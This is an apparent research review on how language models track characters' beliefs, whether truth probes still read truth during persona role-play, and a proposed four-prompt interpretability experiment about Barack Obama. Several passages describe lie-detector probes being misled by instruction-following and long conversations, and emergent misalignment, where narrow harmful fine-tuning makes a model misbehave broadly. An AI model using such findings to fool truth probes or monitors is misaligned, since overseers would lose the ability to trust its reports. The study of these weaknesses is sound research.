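Tracking one belief requires much less than simulating a mind. In a story with two people, an ordering ID only has to distinguish the first from the second, which takes one bit. The IDs link Bob and his bottle to beer, but they don't represent why he chose beer, how he would feel if someone else drank it, or whether he likes his job. If a researcher swaps Bob's ordering ID with Carla's, the network looks up her drink instead of his, and no other information about Bob has to change.

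Psychologists disagree about whether we understand other people by applying general rules about how people think or by imagining ourselves in their place and using our own mind as the model. For the restaurant stories, it is enough to have the rule that people know what they have seen and a way to look up who saw what, so a lookback doesn't need anything like imagining oneself in a character's place. Prakash et al. and Zhu et al. both warn against treating their results as evidence of sentience or consciousness.

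In a fuller model of a person, changing a belief should affect what the person does. There is a little evidence of this. Zhu and colleagues applied the direction they had found with belief questions to questions about what a character would do next, and Mistral's accuracy in false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40%. But an experiment on ordinary facts by Steele and colleagues is a reason for caution. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Their intervention changed the colour the model reported every time, but never changed whom it gave the object to. The separation was less clean in a second model. Changing the belief a model reports for a character might likewise not affect its predictions about what that character does.

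As a harder test, Van Duijn and colleagues suggest altering a represented belief while a model plays a cooperative card game such as Hanabi, where it has to act on what the other players know without being asked about it. They know of no one who has tried this.

All of these stories also use characters the model has no stored facts about. Prakash and colleagues drew theirs from a list of 103 names, and everything the model can use about the Bob who works in the story's restaurant comes from the prompt. If the story were about Obama and his glasses, the model would also recall facts about him from its weights. The experiments don't show whether those facts would affect how it tracks where he thinks his glasses are.

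## Comparing recall with role-play and belief tracking

When a language model writes as Charles Darwin, it draws on stored facts about him, but it also has to write from his viewpoint, including some beliefs that we now know are false. The model's internal activity should still mark those beliefs as false if it only recalls them and puts them in the first person, but should start to mark them as true if it takes on Darwin's view of the world.

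### Sounding like Darwin without agreeing with him

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were invented types such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each persona had two sets of 120 false statements. The first set contained statements the person would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and the second contained statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Because every statement is false, a difference between the sets should reflect the person's views and not whether the statements are true.

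The researchers trained a *truth probe*, which learns to tell true statements from false ones, on 1,600 simple factual statements. They applied it to the vector at the last token of each statement. To compare models, they rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

They created the personas in several ways. The simplest was a *system prompt*, an instruction at the start of the conversation that described the person's identity, era and manner of speaking. In persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 answers written in character. In character training, they started from a written description of the person's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, and then trained it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

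For comparison, they studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it misbehave much more widely. Models trained this way don't play a named person.

With the system prompt alone, the model answered as the person in 100% of identity tests. Fine-tuning reached 98.4%. The internal changes were much smaller:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends false claims when challenged | Reasons from false claims |
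|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover false beliefs from the person's era. In the last row, the shift column covers only statements that deny or praise historical atrocities, while the other columns cover a wider range of falsehoods.

For the challenge, the researchers made the model assert a false claim and then wrote, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models with persona fine-tuning usually withdrew the claim, often while staying in character. They defended 64.9% of the true statements that the person would have accepted, so pressure alone doesn't explain the withdrawals.

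Character training seems to have changed more than how the models speak. It lowered the probe's scores for modern truths that the person's era rejected, and the trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. But the +0.124 is the least certain figure in the table, because Sturgeon and colleagues describe it both as a shift and as the difference between believed and rejected falsehoods at layer 30. At layer 56, that difference was +0.201. Layer 56 is more reliable because a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance around layer 30 when the statements appeared in a chat.

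### How a false belief can stand out without looking true

The system prompt also produced a gap of +0.86 between believed and rejected falsehoods, which seems hard to reconcile with such small shifts. The gap is

$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{believed}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in a group's average score when the model takes on the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues give the separate changes for layer 30. There, the system prompt lowered the score of believed falsehoods by 0.91 and of rejected ones by 1.88, which makes a gap of 0.97. It also lowered the score of true statements that the person would have accepted, by 1.61. Darwin's false beliefs therefore stood out from other falsehoods because their scores fell less, and they didn't move towards "true" at all.

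The gap also appears to be in the probe's raw units, so +0.86 doesn't mean 86% of the way from false to true. Persona fine-tuning had a larger raw gap, +0.93. When the researchers retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model and measured the gap on the scale from 0 to 1, it almost disappeared.

Much of the gap isn't specific to the person either. In another experiment, the researchers left out the persona's name and gave Llama a set of 32 questions and answers about the person's life, which produced a gap of 0.88 at layer 30. Facts about the other personas produced a gap of 0.67, and encyclopedia facts about unrelated topics about 0.35. Reading about almost any historical figure seems to make outdated ideas stand out. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, though, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap on average.

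A separate probe could distinguish falsehoods that people of an era would have believed from those they would have rejected with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. The network therefore has information about these beliefs that is separate from its information about what is true. Recall could explain this, because a model can store the fact that the aether was once a respectable theory as it stores any other fact about the history of science.

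### Whether truth probes work during role-play

A probe can learn to detect something that merely tends to accompany truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models simple questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told them to answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", with an incorrect answer in square brackets, "[11]". One of their probes, which was trained on plain factual statements much like Sturgeon and colleagues' probe, almost always ranked the incorrect answer that followed the instruction above the correct one that didn't. It scored 0.07 on a scale where 1 means true answers always rank above false ones and 0.5 is chance.

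This matters for role-play because a false claim made in character also follows an instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered either as usual or as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When true and false answers both followed the same persona prompt, the plain-statement probe scored 0.607 in Llama 3.3 70B. A new probe that they also trained on prompts telling the model to give wrong answers scored 0.976. A probe can therefore still read what the model would normally say is true while the model speaks as a conspiracy theorist.

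This supports Sturgeon and colleagues' main conclusion but casts some doubt on the exact size of their shifts. Their probe scored 0.92 at layer 56 on ordinary statements in a chat, but that check didn't involve a persona. Von Klinski and colleagues also object that the statements came from the user's side of the conversation, so the model might never have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results when they put the statements in the model's turn, although the model still hadn't chosen them.

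Long conversations may have a stronger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B process replayed conversations in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness or comes to describe itself as a god. Their factuality probe kept working for general science questions, but its scores inverted for questions about the topic of the conversation. This happened even though other models had written the conversations and the researchers had trained the probe to withstand an instruction to give opposite answers. The effect was much weaker when the context was clearly a science-fiction story.

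What the network treats as true may change as a role develops, or the direction may partly track which answer suits the conversation. Nobody has yet reported testing von Klinski and colleagues' improved probe on conversations like these. Until someone does, a researcher studying a long role-play should check a truth probe on questions about the role as well as on unrelated facts.

### The assistant behind the role

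Truth probes don't show what a network adds when it plays a role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma 3 4B in its usual role as an assistant, in four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy), and as a writer of stories about characters.

Many of the assistant's features stayed active when the model played an assigned role. A feature that makes the model validate a user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every role, including the dog. A feature linked to being an artificial system was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples, depending on the role. With one early exception, features for the assistant's traits and identity were almost never active when the model wrote a story. This suggests that a model playing a role is still partly the assistant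 playing that role, but it can write about a character without those features.

The roles became more distinct in later layers, which added features for style and for topics such as "teacher" or "dog". Danilov and colleagues also describe an *immersive simulation mode*, in which the model writes as a character instead of describing one from the outside. One feature associated with this mode was active in 4.3% of ordinary assistant samples, 45% of teacher samples, at least 97.5% of samples for the other roles and 100% of stories. Suppressing it made the model sound like an assistant trying to portray someone. The feature was also active in 23% of ordinary conversations in which users expressed stress about themselves or directed it at the assistant, so the feature doesn't require an assigned role.

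The main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B, but the researchers used strong interventions and relied partly on another language model to interpret the results. All four roles were invented, so the study can't show how a role combines with stored facts about a real person. The topic features could be much like the attributes that enrichment adds to a name.

There is some direct evidence that role-play can follow the same steps as recall, beginning with enrichment at one word. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, told Llama 3.2 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as, for example, a "good student" or an "Asian student". Patching the first MLP layer at the word that distinguished the roles had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position. Attention in the middle layers then used the information. However, the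 roles changed the answers only slightly, and a generic role like "good student" is very different from a specific person like Barack Obama.

### Four prompts about one person

These results suggest a way to compare recall, belief tracking and role-play in a single model. The design proposed below combines published findings, but no study seems to have tried all four of its prompts on one known person. The closest work, by Steele and colleagues, compared stated beliefs, inferred beliefs and reality, but used invented characters and no role-play.

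| Prompt | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "The spouse of Barack Obama is" | Michelle |
| Recorded belief | "The religion of Barack Obama is" | Christianity |
| Missed event | "Barack Obama puts his glasses in a drawer and leaves. An aide moves them to a cabinet. Obama believes his glasses are in the" | drawer |
| First person | An instruction to be Barack Obama, then "Who are you married to?" | Michelle |

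If the aide moved the glasses to a desk, the words "in the" would make "drawer" the likelier answer whatever Obama believed. Obama's religion is also easy to guess, so a real experiment would need a less predictable belief.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be a reasonable first model. The Qwen2.5-7B models have the clearest entity cells, the neurons that give access to facts about one person. Steele and colleagues found that the base version can infer what a character believes from what that character saw. When they swapped which of two painters the character had watched, the predicted belief changed in 99% of cases. A researcher would still have to confirm that the model can answer questions about the story with the glasses.

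If the network only recalls stored facts about Obama, we would expect the following:

| | Fact | Recorded belief | Missed event | First person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | "Obama", then the final token | "Obama", then the final token | No stored answer at "Obama" | The name in the instruction, then the start of the reply |
| Depth | Early and middle layers at the name, later attention at the end | As for a fact | No particular depth, since there is nothing to retrieve | As for a fact, with style added in later layers |
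| Words that matter | The name and "spouse" | The name and "religion" | Not the words that say he left | The name and the question |
| Updating | None when he misses an event | None when he misses an event | Same answer whether or not he saw the move | Facts stay the same in his voice |
| Suppressing his entity cell | The answer disappears | The answer disappears | Little effect | The answer disappears, but the voice may remain |

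The first prompt shows how this model recalls facts about Obama. If the model retrieves his religion in the same layers, and loses it when the researcher suppresses the same cell, there is no reason to think that it works out his religion by modelling his mind. If it is recalling his religion, an extra sentence about what Obama can see shouldn't change the answer. In the experiments by Steele and colleagues, such a sentence changed none of Qwen's answers about beliefs that the text stated outright.

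Recall and belief tracking make different predictions for the story about the glasses. A network that tracks Obama's belief should answer "drawer" if he left, and "cabinet" if he watched the aide or the aide told him about the move. If it uses a lookback, the final token should contain a pointer to "drawer" or "cabinet" in the story before it contains the word itself. Prakash and colleagues found this change from pointer to word in the upper half of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, well after the layers where recall usually enriches a name.

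Suppressing Obama's cell should do little here even if the network tracks his belief perfectly, because a lookback only needs to distinguish Obama from the aide, as it would an invented Bob. If suppression made the model answer "cabinet", it might have removed stored information that the model uses to predict Obama's beliefs, or it might only have stopped the network from matching "Obama" in the question to "Barack Obama" in the story. Asking who put the glasses in the drawer would help separate these explanations. If the model can't answer that either, suppression has disrupted how the model processes the story.

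A researcher could test whether the model combines stored facts about a person with new events by changing the story so that the belief depends on both. Suppose the aide leaves a note in German saying where the glasses are. Angela Merkel would learn from the note that they are in the cabinet, while someone who doesn't read German would still look in the drawer. If the model has a usable entity cell for Merkel, suppressing it should change the belief the model predicts for her. This would be better evidence of a model of a particular person than the original story, though the model could also produce this result by recalling her language and applying a simple rule about notes.

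The first-person prompt has the model answer the question about Obama's spouse as Obama himself. Yona and colleagues' suppression method suits this prompt because it scales a cell's activation at every token position, so it would also act on his name in the instruction. If the model can no longer name Michelle but still speaks as a former president, its stored facts about Obama are at least partly separate from its role-play.

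The researcher should then tell the glasses story in the first person and let "Obama" say where he will look. If changing the represented belief changes both this answer and the third-person one, the network probably uses the same representation of his belief in both. The evidence would be stronger if the change also affected what he does next, such as which piece of furniture he asks the aide to open.

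### Controls and false alarms

Several findings that might look like signs of a simulated person have simpler explanations:

| Finding | Simpler explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's career, religion and opinions are all active at his name | Enrichment of a famous name | See whether the same attributes are active when the prompt asks only for his spouse |
| The network contains both "drawer" and "cabinet" | Keeping track of the story | Replace Obama's belief with a photograph that shows the glasses in the drawer |
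| A truth probe gives his false beliefs higher scores | Obeying instructions, or reading about the period | Ask for wrong answers without a persona, and supply someone else's biography |
| Features for immersion are active | Writing as any character | Ask the model to be a dog |
| His answer survives suppression of a cell | A redundant path to the same fact | Measure whether later layers contribute more than before |

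The photograph is an important control because Steele and colleagues found shared machinery for beliefs and paintings. If an intervention changes the model's answers about what Obama believes and what the photograph shows equally well, it acts on something more general than a representation of his mind.

Enrichment is the easiest process to mistake for a model of a mind, because it grows with how much the network has stored about a person. Obama's name will bring up far more facts than an obscure senator's, even if the network models neither person's mind. Comparing Obama with Trump removes most of the difference in fame, and comparing him with an invented character, Bob, shows what the story can supply without any stored facts.

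Probes can also find a distinction that the network doesn't use at the position being probed. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Steele and colleagues could tell perfectly from the vector at a colour word whether the colour came from a sentence about a belief or one about reality. But the network selects between belief and reality at the end of the question. A probe for "Obama believes this" therefore needs an intervention to show that the network uses what the probe finds.

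Interventions also need a control. In one test by Steele and colleagues, adding a hand-built direction changed 48% of a model's answers in the intended way, which is within the 16% to 58% range that 20 random directions of the same length produced. Directions the researchers trained for the purpose did much better than random ones, so they would be a better choice for changing Obama's belief about his glasses.

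### What a positive result would leave open about experience

Suppose the network passes every test by tracking what Obama has seen, combining this with stored facts about him, and using the resulting belief to determine what he says and does. That would be good evidence that the network has a working model of some of his beliefs, but not that this model feels anything. A card-playing program can keep a table of which cards each player has seen, update it after every turn, and use it to choose a move, but few people would say the table has experiences.

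The four prompts also test beliefs, but the moral worry is mainly about suffering. A network could record that Obama is sad the way it records that a cup is red, and use that record to write a convincing sad speech. Finding the record would not show whether anything in the network is sad.

A large change in what a network treats as true is no better evidence of a simulated person. The largest change Sturgeon and colleagues measured came from emergent misalignment, where the model wasn't playing anyone in particular.

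Even if we had other reasons to think a model has experiences, these tests wouldn't show whose experiences they are. Danilov and colleagues point out that features shared by the assistant and a role don't establish that both belong to one subject of experience, and that features specific to a role don't establish a new subject. When a model speaks as Obama, the internal evidence is compatible with one subject playing a part, a second subject, or no subject.
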